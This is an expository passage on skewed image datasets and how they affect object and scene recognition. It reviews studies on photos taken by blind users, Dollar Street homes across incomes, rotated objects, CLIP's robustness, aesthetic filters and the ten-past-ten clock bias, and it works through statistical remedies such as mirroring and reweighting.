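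Training on odd poses helped only with the objects used in training. AlexNet's error rate on them fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent, but on seven other objects of the same kinds it was still 89.2 percent. With so few objects to learn from, the network had little chance to learn how turning a bus changes its appearance, and learned only what particular buses look like upside down.

Many of these poses, such as an overturned school bus, are rare in life, so the experiments show much more about what the networks had learned than about how often they would fail in practice. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes a cleaner design, in which people and networks see the same object upright and rotated, both times without a background, so that only rotation can explain a difference. A particular network had misclassified half of the rotated pictures,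 so the study analyses the other half separately.

### Photographs that blind people take

VizWiz is a phone app that lets blind people photograph something and ask a question about it. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) presents the first public collection of such pictures. The photographers couldn't see the screen to compose a picture in the usual way, and they cared about finding out what was in front of them, not about how the picture looked. Their pictures are often blurred or badly lit, and some have a finger over the lens.

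For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), five online workers marked the flaws in each picture. Bafghi and Gurari then labelled 8,900 of the pictures with 200 of ImageNet's categories and tested 100 image-recognition models on them (*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, 2023). They counted an answer as correct if it matched any labelled object in the picture, which avoids much of the ambiguity that Borji found in ObjectNet.

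The recognisers scored about 36 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. The best one scored 57 percent, compared with 87 percent on ImageNet. The drop was about 42 points on pictures with flaws and 32 on pictures marked as having none. The next table gives the average drop for each flaw, compared with the unflawed pictures.

| Flaw | Number of pictures | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the view | 169 | 17.5 |
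| Rotated picture | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Part of the object outside the frame | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |

Rotation lowered scores by more than twice as many points as blur, although only blur destroys information. A person can tilt their head to read a tin lying on its side. The recognisers had apparently come to depend on objects being upright, as the detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested did. Rotated pictures may also have had other flaws, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each flaw.

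The loss was 32 points on pictures classed as unflawed and 42 points on those classed as flawed, which doesn't quite rule out bad photography as the main explanation. A picture counted as flawed if two of the five workers named the same flaw, and as unflawed if two of them saw none. At least 1,995 of the 7,147 pictures with such marks must fall into both groups. This overlap makes the groups look more alike than they are, so the effect of flaws is probably larger than the 10-point difference. Even so, much of the loss on unflawed pictures must have other causes, such as unfamiliar products, unusual distances or the particular choice of 200 categories.

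These pictures are closer to daily life than ImageNet, but they aren't a representative sample of it either. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, and about two-thirds would most often turn to AI to read a food label, identify toiletries or identify an unknown item at home. Objects that people already recognise, such as their own bed, are therefore probably underrepresented. The labelled test set also leaves out the worst pictures, because a picture qualified only if at least two of its five written descriptions mentioned the same object.

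Flaws vary with the task too. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) reports a diary study in which blind people sent in 316 photographs from daily life. Only 8 percent were blurred, but in about half the subject was partly hidden or cut off, and 64 percent were badly lit, perhaps because someone who can't see has little reason to turn on a light before taking a picture.

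### Unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar photographs

A recogniser may fail on such a picture because its training data contained few examples of the object or few photographs of that kind. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes better than most in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*. They tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of pictures from blind users and on COCO and Open Images, with the same number of options in each test. Average accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the blind users' pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

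One of the collections, ORBIT, consists of videos in which 67 people filmed their own belongings. Some of the objects are common, such as keys, while others help people with impaired sight, such as guide canes and Braille note-takers. The same people filmed both kinds with the same phones, so the photography should be roughly equal. When each object was filmed alone, CLIP recognised 58.9 percent of the ordinary objects and 41.8 percent of the assistive ones. When they were filmed among other objects, it recognised 50.9 percent of the ordinary objects and 25.8 percent of the assistive ones.

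Unfamiliarity therefore lowered scores by about 17 points in the simple scenes and 25 in the cluttered ones. Clutter lowered the score for ordinary objects by 8 points and for assistive objects by 16, so the two problems made each other worse. Massiceti and colleagues also counted how often each kind of object appeared in the captions of three web-scale collections. After adjusting for the number of names searched, they found assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary ones. The comparison of scores isn't perfect, because some assistive devices are plain boxes that anyone might mistake for something else.

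Garg and colleagues compared flawed and unflawed photographs of roughly the same kind of object. They asked four newer vision-language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify household products in 1,859 VizWiz pictures. The best score was 98 percent on pictures without flaws, 75 percent on flawed pictures and 69 percent on those with more than one flaw. Their examples include a tilted packet of cake mix and a badly framed cereal box, which sighted people can identify but none of the four models got fully right.

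This task is stricter than Bafghi and Gurari's, since a correct answer must name the product, not just "packet". For well-taken pictures of American groceries, the losses of the earlier recognisers had thus almost disappeared by 2025, while bad photography still caused one error in four. Groceries are easy in one way, because the name is printed on the front, but this also makes them sensitive to blur and framing, which can hide the name while leaving the packet's shape visible.

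### Household objects at different incomes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries, made to show how people live at different incomes. Photographers visited each home and photographed the same list of things, such as the soap, the toothbrushes and the place where people sleep. Families did not choose which of their belongings to photograph, although they agreed to the visit and may have tidied up for it.

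In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) ran the pictures through five commercial recognition services and one publicly available network. They used 117 categories, leaving out abstract ones such as a family's most loved item. Each system gave five guesses per picture, and people judged whether any matched the label. Accuracy was about 10 percent lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month, adjusted for local prices, than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems showed the same pattern.

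The examples suggest two reasons for the gap. Some objects look different, such as a bar of soap from a home in Nepal, which all six systems mistook for food. Others are in different surroundings, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. DeVries and colleagues trace the gap partly to the collections, whose pictures come mostly from North America and Europe, and partly to the habit of searching in English. On Flickr, the same search in Hindi returned visibly different pictures.

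Labels also contribute to these failures. Dollar Street labels some objects by function, so its "refrigerators" category can include pots that people in poorer homes use to keep things cool. A model that answers "pot" has identified the object correctly but is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a relabelling of the whole collection that records both function and object, so that a straw mat in the "bed" category is labelled as a straw mat used for sleeping.

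*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how common such labels are. Annotators disputed the labels of 18 percent of the pictures they checked. People from several countries then reviewed the disputed pictures and rejected a little under half of the labels, or roughly 9 percent of all the labels checked. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected about as many as people from elsewhere, so the disputes weren't just due to outsiders failing to recognise local objects. Toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes caused the most disagreement. If these cases are concentrated in poorer homes, they could explain a fair part of a 10 percent gap, but the paper doesn't break them down by income.

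The main aim of Gustafson and colleagues was to find out what makes the pictures hard. Annotators compared about 14,000 of them with three typical pictures of the same category and marked how each one differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour and texture. For each factor, the researchers then calculated

(P(factor | error) − P(factor)) / P(factor)

which is 0 if the factor is as common among a model's errors as among all pictures, and 1 if it is twice as common. For CLIP in low-income homes, texture scored highest, at 1.7. Annotators had marked texture in 10.2 percent of the pictures from those homes and in only 2.0 percent of those from high-income homes. Occlusion and dark lighting were also linked to errors there, while image resolution had almost no relation to accuracy.

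Texture belongs to the object, since a bare wooden sofa differs from an upholstered one however anyone photographs it. Occlusion and darkness in these pictures may also result from the home itself rather than from poor photography. A small room leaves the photographer little space to step back, and a room without electric light is dark. A dim photograph of such a room is accurate, and bringing in a lamp would make the photograph more like typical web images but less faithful to the room. For homes, then, it is not always possible to separate the effect of an unfamiliar object from that of an unfamiliar style of photograph.

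The typical pictures were the ones that another recogniser had identified most confidently. The factors therefore measure how much a picture differs from those that recognisers already identify easily, so the link between larger differences and more errors is to be expected. The breakdown by factor is more useful than the overall link. CLIP's accuracy was up to 25.7 percent lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones, even when it was allowed five guesses per picture.

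### Rooms as people live in them and as they advertise them

The studies of household objects do not show whether models can recognise the rooms themselves. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) used 1,193 Dollar Street pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms to test networks trained on Places, the collection whose makers had searched for messy kitchens as well as stylish ones.

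| Network | Places test pictures (percent correct) | Dollar Street (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53 | 21 |
| ResNet-18 | 55 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 | 55 | 33 |

The networks chose from 365 kinds of place in both tests, but the Places scores average over all 365, while the Dollar Street scores cover only four, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Comparisons within Dollar Street avoid this problem, and they show a strong, steady rise in accuracy with family income. The errors also hint at what the networks had learned about how homes look. For 27 percent of the pictures, a network's five best guesses included a label such as "jail cell", "junkyard" or "slum".

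Greene and colleagues then collected a second set of pictures from Airbnb, where owners show their homes to paying guests. They left out hotels and the more expensive half of the listings in each region. With the two sets, we can compare homes as people live in them with homes as people advertise them. The table shows how GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, did on both sets. Countries are grouped by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

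| Development of the country | Dollar Street, correct (percent) | Dollar Street, vague answers (percent) | Airbnb, correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 37 | 79 |
| Medium | 56 | 34 | 80 |
| High | 79 | 15 | 81 |
| Very high | 91 | 5 | 82 |

Accuracy on Dollar Street more than doubled from the least to the most developed countries, but on Airbnb it hardly changed. This difference would be expected if preparing a home for guests makes it look like the rooms in web collections, because the preparation should raise accuracy most where ordinary homes differ most from those rooms.

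Wealth is another possible explanation. A family that lets a room to tourists in a poor country is probably much better off than its neighbours, so the Airbnb pictures may show different homes and not just tidier ones. The Airbnb scores are also based on only 887 pictures from 12 countries. In the most developed countries, GPT-4V did worse on the advertised homes than on the lived-in ones, which staging can't explain. This may be because Greene labelled each Airbnb picture with the best-fitting Places category instead of choosing from only four rooms.

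GPT-4V also often gave vague answers, such as "room" or "dwelling" instead of "bedroom". Assuming that such answers counted as wrong, it gave a definitely wrong answer for about 20 percent of the pictures from the least developed countries, 10 percent in the next group, and 4 to 6 percent in the top two. Much of the gap on Dollar Street therefore comes from vague answers rather than definite errors. Greene and colleagues suggest that the model may have been uncertain, or that OpenAI had trained it to avoid labels that might offend.

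In some of the homes, "room" may be the best answer. A family that cooks, eats and sleeps in one space doesn't have a bedroom in the sense that Places uses the word, and the corner with the stove is a kitchen only by function. Researchers could test the effect of staging better by photographing each room unannounced, then again from the same spot after asking the owner to prepare it for a listing.

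## Whether larger collections close the gap

Many of the recognisers that failed in ordinary homes had learned from about a million labelled pictures. Web-scale collections are hundreds or thousands of times larger. It might seem that billions of pictures must include mugs from every side and plenty of unmade beds, so a model trained on them should cope with any kitchen or bedroom. Goldman and Tsotsos write that a similar assumption was once common in the field, that a collection represents the visual world because it contains millions of images.

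The argument that larger collections close the gap combines three claims: that a larger collection contains the rare cases (coverage), that a model trained on it gets them right (learning), and that the collection contains them in everyday proportions (representativeness). A collection with ten thousand photographs of unmade beds and a million of made ones covers unmade beds but does not show them in everyday proportions, and a model trained on it may or may not get them right.

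### Coverage

Size helps most with coverage. If a case makes up a share q of the pictures that a crawler finds, a collection of n pictures contains nq examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−nq). For a view that appears in one web picture in 100 million, a random sample of 14 million web pictures, as many as ImageNet has, would have an 87 percent chance of containing no examples. A sample of a billion would contain about ten on average, and its chance of containing none would be less than 1 in 20,000.

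Two gaps remain in a collection of any realistic size. The first is scenes that nobody publishes, which even a larger collection won't contain. The second is combinations of uncommon features. Suppose one mug picture in 50 shows the mug from above, one in 50 is dim, one in 50 shows the mug half under water and one in 50 has the handle on the left. If these features are independent, all four occur together in one picture in 6.25 million, so even a million mug pictures will probably not include one. A model would have to infer what such a mug looks like from pictures that show one or two of the features.

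Including an object in a collection also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to recognise it. Guide canes and Braille note-takers appear in web-scale collections, but Massiceti and colleagues found that CLIP recognised them much less reliably than ordinary objects.

### Learning from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, provided the first strong evidence that web-scale training makes recognisers less dependent on familiar kinds of picture. It consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training uses large batches of captioned pictures. If s_ij is the similarity between the numbers for picture i and those for caption j, training adjusts both networks to raise

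exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)

for every picture in the batch, where τ controls how much the closest matches count. The value approaches 1 when a picture is much closer to its own caption than to anyone else's. Training does the same for each caption across all the pictures.

The finished model can name objects without further training. A user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a mug", and the model returns the category whose phrase best matches the picture. Because captions replace labels, people don't have to vote on whether each picture is a good example of its category, which let OpenAI train on 400 million pictures.

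*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP made recognisers more robust on both ObjectNet, the household photographs with assigned positions, and ImageNetV2, after several years of research had produced no technique that did so on either.

### Effective robustness

A higher score on ObjectNet is not enough to show this, because recognisers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other tests too. Researchers therefore compare a model's score with the one its ImageNet accuracy predicts. They plot the scores of many ImageNet-trained recognisers on the old test against their scores on the new one and fit a line, β, through the points. For a new model,

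effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the old test)

Fang and colleagues report that most recognisers score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while CLIP models score only about 6 points lower. A typical recogniser that scores 75 percent on ImageNet should therefore score about 63 on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score should score about 69. The CLIP model's effective robustness would be 69 − 63 = 6 points.

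A smaller drop does not always mean higher effective robustness. Suppose the fitted line is β(x) = 1.1x − 19.5, which also gives 63 for a score of 75. For a recogniser that scores 85, the line predicts 74. If it does score 74, it drops 11 points, compared with 12 for the recogniser that fell from 75 to 63, but its effective robustness is zero because its score matches the prediction.

The comparison favours CLIP in one way. Recognisers trained on ImageNet have an advantage on ImageNet's own test because it shares the skew of their training pictures. CLIP learned from other pictures, so it has less of this advantage to lose on a different test. Part of the reason it sits above the line may be only that neither test shares the skew of its training pictures.

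### What produced the gain

CLIP differed from earlier recognisers in at least five ways that could explain the gain: the number of training pictures, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases in testing, and the matching method. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one network on the pictures and these texts, using CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the first network's training with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

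They also tried removing most of the language from the training. They first trained a network to match altered versions of the same picture, using nearly 15 million pictures from YFCC without their captions. They then labelled 1.7 million of these pictures by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, and finished the training on those. This network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 37.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

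Fang and colleagues found that more than a hundred variations in the test phrases had no real effect on robustness, and neither did other matching methods applied to ImageNet. For the effect of the number of pictures, they rely on earlier research in which training on a random part of a collection lowered accuracy on both tests but left the recogniser on the same line. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from which pictures it learned from.

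This conclusion undermines the claim that a larger collection is enough to close the gap. More pictures from the same source make a recogniser more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but its score on unfamiliar ones stays about where its score on familiar ones predicts. A larger collection raises effective robustness only if the kinds of picture in it also change.

Fang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's 400 million pictures because they are private. Most of their networks were right less than half the time on ImageNet, so their findings may not hold for much more accurate models. A follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), agrees that comparisons must control for the training pictures but leaves the cause of CLIP's robustness open.

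YFCC comes from Flickr, as does a large part of ImageNet, so similar people took both sets of pictures. The main difference arose later, when ImageNet's makers searched by category and annotators voted on the results. The YFCC result therefore supports Shirali and Hardt's account of annotators narrowing a category. It can't show that a larger collection corrects photographers' habits, because those habits shaped both sets.

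### Objects in unusual poses

Rotated objects test whether models can handle views that people seldom photograph. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* compares people and models on 51 kinds of object. Each picture showed an object upright or rotated, and people and models chose between two names for it, so guessing would score 50 percent. People first saw each picture for either 150 or 40 milliseconds, depending on their group, followed by flickering noise that cut short further processing. They then saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average.

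| Viewer | Upright (percent correct) | Rotated (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Average of five image-only networks | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

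Rotation made no difference to people when they had unlimited time. When limited to 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the image-only networks but made different mistakes. The networks mostly agreed with one another about which pictures were hard, and all mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its legs. People seemed to rely more on overall structure, and confused a jellyfish with a lampshade.

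The networks' average accuracy is lower than it would be on random poses, because another network had failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures in the test but failed on only 14.5 percent of random poses. If the pictures that network failed on are weighted to count for 14.5 percent of the rotated pictures, the average rises from 67 to about 76 percent.

One of the five networks, SWAG, had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. It named every upright object correctly but only 70 percent of the rotated ones, so billions of pictures were not enough for it to learn these views. However, all five networks were trained last on ImageNet, and Fang and colleagues cite research in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during such training. SWAG may therefore have lost some of what it learned from Instagram.

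Gemini 1.5 Flash did nearly as well as people with unlimited time. It is unclear from the study whether this was because a language model can reconsider a picture in light of the two names or because its training data were different. None of these models is newer than 2024, so the two-choice test is probably close to solved by now, but naming a rotated object without options is harder.

The results of Garg and colleagues suggest that recognising well-photographed groceries is also nearly solved, although flawed photographs still caused many errors in 2025. Scores on ObjectNet are harder to interpret because robustness tests usually include only the categories it shares with ImageNet, which leaves out nearly two-thirds of ObjectNet's categories. Researchers considered this reduced set biased, so they built a version with all of the categories for *Perception Encoder* (2025).

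### Filters that select again

Web-scale collections don't use annotators' votes, but most use a filter instead. LAION-400M, for example, excludes pictures that CLIP scored as poor matches for their captions. This filtering removes many unsuitable pictures, but it also makes a picture's chance of selection depend on how well an earlier model recognised what it shows. A photograph of a mug lying on its side in a sink may score lower than a catalogue photograph of a mug, even if both have the caption "mug".

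The filter is one more factor in the selection function s(x). Suppose 95 percent of the mug pictures on the web show a canonical view, and the filter keeps 60 percent of those but only 20 percent of the others. The odds of a canonical view rise from 19:1 to 57:1, and the share of other views falls from 5 percent to 1.7 percent. If the next filter is a model trained on this collection, its training data will contain even fewer of the other views, and it may give them lower scores still.

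DataComp-1B may be an example, since Zeng and colleagues suspected that filtering had narrowed its range of objects. They did not compare the collection before and after filtering, so the evidence is indirect. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines what DataComp's CLIP filter keeps and discards, but it covers the representation of different groups of people, not views of objects.

Some collections also use a filter for beauty. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that uses CLIP's description of a picture to predict how much people would like it on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion pictures with scores of at least 4.5 from a collection of 5.86 billion. About 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or more. Stability AI trained the first versions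 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures selected this way.

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works of art, mostly paintings. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39 percent of the works but 73 percent of those that scored at least 6.5. They also scored pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 2,498 pictures of musical instruments reached 6.5, and only one of the 37,709 pictures of European sculpture and decorative arts did.

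In a small random sample of the art, museum and web pictures, all 27 with scores of at least 6.5 showed landscapes, cities or people, while half of the 40 with scores below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. The predictor therefore seems to give lower scores to pictures of ordinary things, whereas a caption filter probably favours clear pictures of them.

The predictor's training data help explain which pictures it scores highly. About 60 percent of the pictures came from a website for photography competitions, where members had rated them, and most of the rest were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts. The researchers who gathered the competition pictures found that the ones that divided voters tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only the average rating, so it gives a mediocre score to a picture that some people love and others hate.

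These comparisons can't separate a picture's subject from its technical quality, because landscapes on the web may be better photographs than pictures of pots. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), another audit of such predictors, argues for isolating one property within the same image. It concludes that the predictors give higher scores mainly for image fidelity, with only weak and inconsistent demographic bias on real faces. If so, these filters may also discard dim and blurred pictures of any subject, and many ordinary rooms are dim. LAION's predictor has mostly been used for image generators, so its effect on recognisers is less certain.

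### Ten past ten

Photographic conventions can survive in very large collections, and clocks are an example. Advertisers have photographed watches set to about ten past ten for decades, and *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) cites an experiment in which people responded more positively to watches showing that time.

Clocks also have a known everyday distribution, unlike bedrooms and mugs. A working clock shows every time equally often. It reads between 10:06 and 10:14 for eight minutes in every 720, or 1.1 percent of the time. Counting only waking hours would raise the figure to only about 2 percent.

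Cazzaniga asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical clocks without mentioning a time. Of the dials they produced, 72 percent showed a time within that range. The figure was 74 percent for the 20 current models and 69 percent for the 32 older ones. Ten past ten is only a mistake if the prompt asks for another time, so Cazzaniga also asked the current models for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in three different ways.

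| Request | All three clocks correct (percent) | All three at ten past ten (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69 |
| Times in digits | 34 | 21 |
| Position of each hand described in words | 30 | 18 |
| The same words plus a drawing of the dials | 75 | 2 |

Two of the models drew every requested time correctly from the text alone, while three others set the hands to ten past ten on every dial until they received the drawing. In a pilot study, six pictures had the requested time written on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at ten past ten. These generators had evidently processed the request but did not position the hands to match. Some of the improvement with the drawing may have come from simpler dials, because several models copied the drawing's flat style.

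Cazzaniga considers it plausible that the habit comes from advertising photographs but did not test this. The 72 percent is also not an estimate of how many training photographs show that time, because a generator that tends to produce the most typical picture can turn a modest majority in its training data into nearly all of its output.

Models show a similar bias when reading clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73 percent of real clock photographs and 51 percent of computer-drawn clocks. The drawn clocks are better evidence of the bias, because some of the photographed clocks may really have shown 10:10. A smaller version of the model gave that answer for 24 percent of the photographs, and for only 3 percent after further training on clocks with more evenly spread times. These last two percentages match 14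 and 2 pictures out of 59, so the sample was probably small, but the drop is large.

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) likewise suspect that models misread clocks because their training pictures show too few different times. They tested GPT-4.1 on unfamiliar kinds of clock and questioned whether it had learned to tell the time or had only learned patterns in its training data.

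Scores on ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces, have risen quickly (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). When Alek Safar launched the test in September 2025, the best model read 13.3 percent of the clocks correctly, and five people read 89.1 percent. The median error was one hour for that model and three minutes for people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a top score of 50.1 percent. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for people.

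Memorised answers probably don't explain the rise, because Safar keeps the full set of clocks private, as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports. But a rise on ClockBench does not show how much one habit has declined. Models must also recognise impossible hand positions and do sums with times, and ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* suggests the difficulty may lie in reasoning about pictures.

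The web surely contains many photographs of clocks at every time of day, in kitchens and railway stations for instance, so coverage is unlikely to be the problem. The generators' results vary, which suggests that models trained on large amounts of web data can differ greatly in how much they learn from the less common times. A higher score from a current model also doesn't have to come from more web pictures, because, as Illingworth points out, anyone can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like.

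### Whether any number of images is enough

Even if a model has learned to handle every case, somebody may have to prove it. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that no number of test images can do this without a defined population and random sampling. Their formula for the expected squared error of a test score depends on ρ, the correlation between an image's presence in the sample and the model's success on it. For a sample of n images from a population of N, where n is less than half of N, the average of ρ² can be at most n/(N − n). Putting this limit into the formula gives

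expected squared error ≤ (N − 1)/N × σ²

This limit does not depend on the sample size n. Since σ², the variance of the model's success, can be as large as 1/4, the limit allows a typical error of 50 percentage points even in a test with a trillion images.

Goldman and Tsotsos also stress that any collection must be a tiny fraction of the images a model could be given. If there are 10²⁰ of them, a billion is one in 100 billion. A tiny fraction is enough if the sample is random, since 10,000 random images would measure accuracy to within about one point in a population of any size. The problem is non-random selection, even when the correlation ρ is very small. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, ρ can't exceed about three in a million, but at that value the score may be worthless. Goldman and Tsotsos use 0.1 as an example of a small correlation, but ρ can be that large only when the sample contains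 at least about 1 percent of the population.

Testing a model's reliability can take fairly few images if they are sampled properly. An international standard for safety equipment allows seldom-used parts at its strictest level to fail at most once in 10,000 uses. About 30,000 random test images with no failures would demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. Web photographs could not demonstrate it for household scenes, however many were used, because they are not a random sample of those scenes.

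Re-weighting could correct the mix of times shown in a non-random sample of clock photographs, because we know how often each time occurs. But the photographs of clocks at 4:25 may still be unusually well lit, and weighting them by time can't correct that. Bedroom photographs can't be re-weighted in the same way, because nobody has the counts for the whole population of bedrooms that the weights would require.

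The main reply is that a useful model may not need representative data. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that such models can be very useful where safety is not critical. Their argument also concerns test images, which serve a different purpose from training images. A model may need many examples of a hard case to learn it, even if the case is rare in everyday life, so a collection that matches everyday proportions can be poor training data.

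Skew also costs less as a model improves. The gap between its accuracy on the collection and on everyday scenes depends on the covariance between a scene's chance of selection and the model's accuracy on it. If the model is equally accurate on every scene, the covariance is zero, however skewed the collection. It need not be perfect either. Suppose that no kind of scene is more than k times as common in everyday life as in the collection. Then

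everyday error rate ≤ k × error rate on the collection

In the bedroom example, 80 percent of real bedrooms are untidy, but only 20 percent of those in the collection are. Untidy rooms are therefore four times as common in life as in the collection, so k is 4 if the collection is representative within each group. A model with an error rate of 10 percent on the collection could be wrong about up to 40 percent of real bedrooms, while one with an error rate of 1 percent could be wrong about up to 4 percent. The second model might be adequate for sorting someone's photographs, even though it learned from a collection that reverses the true proportions.

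The limit holds only if the collection covers every kind of scene. If people see a kind of scene but never publish images of it, k is infinite, so even a perfect score on the collection sets no limit on the model's errors on such scenes.

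## Correcting the skew

Every remedy for a skewed collection depends on an assumption about the images that are missing or rare. Mirroring and cropping work if a program can compute the missing images from pictures already in the collection, and weighting works if the images needed are present but rare. Other methods compare several collections, assuming that all show the same category with different biases. If none of these assumptions holds, someone has to take new photographs or generate images with a program.

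### Mirroring and cropping

Torralba and Efros suggested flipping pictures left to right to deal with the right-facing mug handles. Training programs usually do this at random, so that each picture appears in mirror image about half of the times it comes up. If q(x) is the share of picture x in the collection and Mx is its mirror image, the recogniser in effect learns from

½ q(x) + ½ q(Mx)

A picture and its mirror image are equally common in this mixture, however lopsided q was. The method adds almost no computation and doesn't require measuring the skew first. It is also exact for a plain mug, because the mirror image is a photograph someone could have taken from the other side.

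Flipping works less well for objects whose left and right sides differ. Torralba and Efros warn that any lettering comes out backwards. A clock at 10:10 becomes a clock at 1:50, so a model trained to tell the time from flipped pictures with their original labels would learn wrong answers. Flipping also doesn't create a view from above, because it reverses the azimuth and any tilt of the camera but leaves the elevation and distance unchanged. Flipping a thousand side views of mugs only adds a thousand more side views.

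Torralba and Efros also suggest small distortions and automatic crops. Cropping counteracts centring because it can move a mug into a corner of the frame or cut off its handle. But it also makes the object larger in the frame, and objects in web photographs are already too large. An object that fills 36 percent of a picture, the average in ImageNet's detection set, fills 72 percent of a crop with half the area. Shrinking it to 9 percent, the average in SUN, would require a picture with four times the area, including surroundings that the photographer left out.

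Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, think of randomly flipping, cropping and recolouring training pictures as removing features. A recogniser trained this way can't depend much on direction, position or exact colour, which helps on other collections if those are the features that differ. They used all of these changes when they trained networks on three of four collections (Caltech-101, LabelMe, SUN and PASCAL) and tested them on the fourth. With no special method for dealing with bias, the networks averaged 77.4 percent accuracy, compared with 75.9 for the best result published before. They suspected that the altered pictures were one reason, but they had also used a larger network and tuned it carefully, and they did not test the changes separately.

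In one cited study, strong changes of this kind raised accuracy on unfamiliar pictures without lowering it on familiar ones. The *Noise or Signal* experiments are better evidence because they changed only the backgrounds. Training on random backgrounds greatly improved accuracy on test pictures that also had random backgrounds, but slightly reduced it on the originals.

### Giving rare pictures more weight

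If a collection contains the missing views but too few of them, training can count those pictures more. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, set out the standard method. Each picture x gets the weight

w(x) = p_everyday(x) / p_collection(x)

and the program multiplies the penalty for a mistake on x by w(x). Views that are over-represented turn up too often but count for less, and the two effects cancel. The average weighted penalty over the collection therefore equals the average plain penalty over everyday scenes.

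Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted pictures now decide much of it. The effective sample size measures the loss:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted pictures that would give an equally precise average. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting survey samples, traces the measure to the statistician Kish and notes that it assumes the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged.

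Suppose that 20 of 1,000 mug photographs show the mug from above, and that 33 percent of the views counted in real kitchens are from above. Each overhead picture then gets a weight of 0.33/0.02 = 16.5, and each of the others gets 0.67/0.98, or about 0.684. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,903, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/5,903, or about 169 images.

This trade-off is reasonable in a test set. If a recogniser correctly names 40 percent of the mugs seen from above and 90 percent of the rest, its unweighted score on the collection is 89 percent. Its weighted score is 73.5 percent, which is the correct estimate for the kitchens. The standard error of the weighted score is about 3.7 points, nearly all of it from the 20 overhead pictures. A random sample of 169 kitchen views would give about the same precision.

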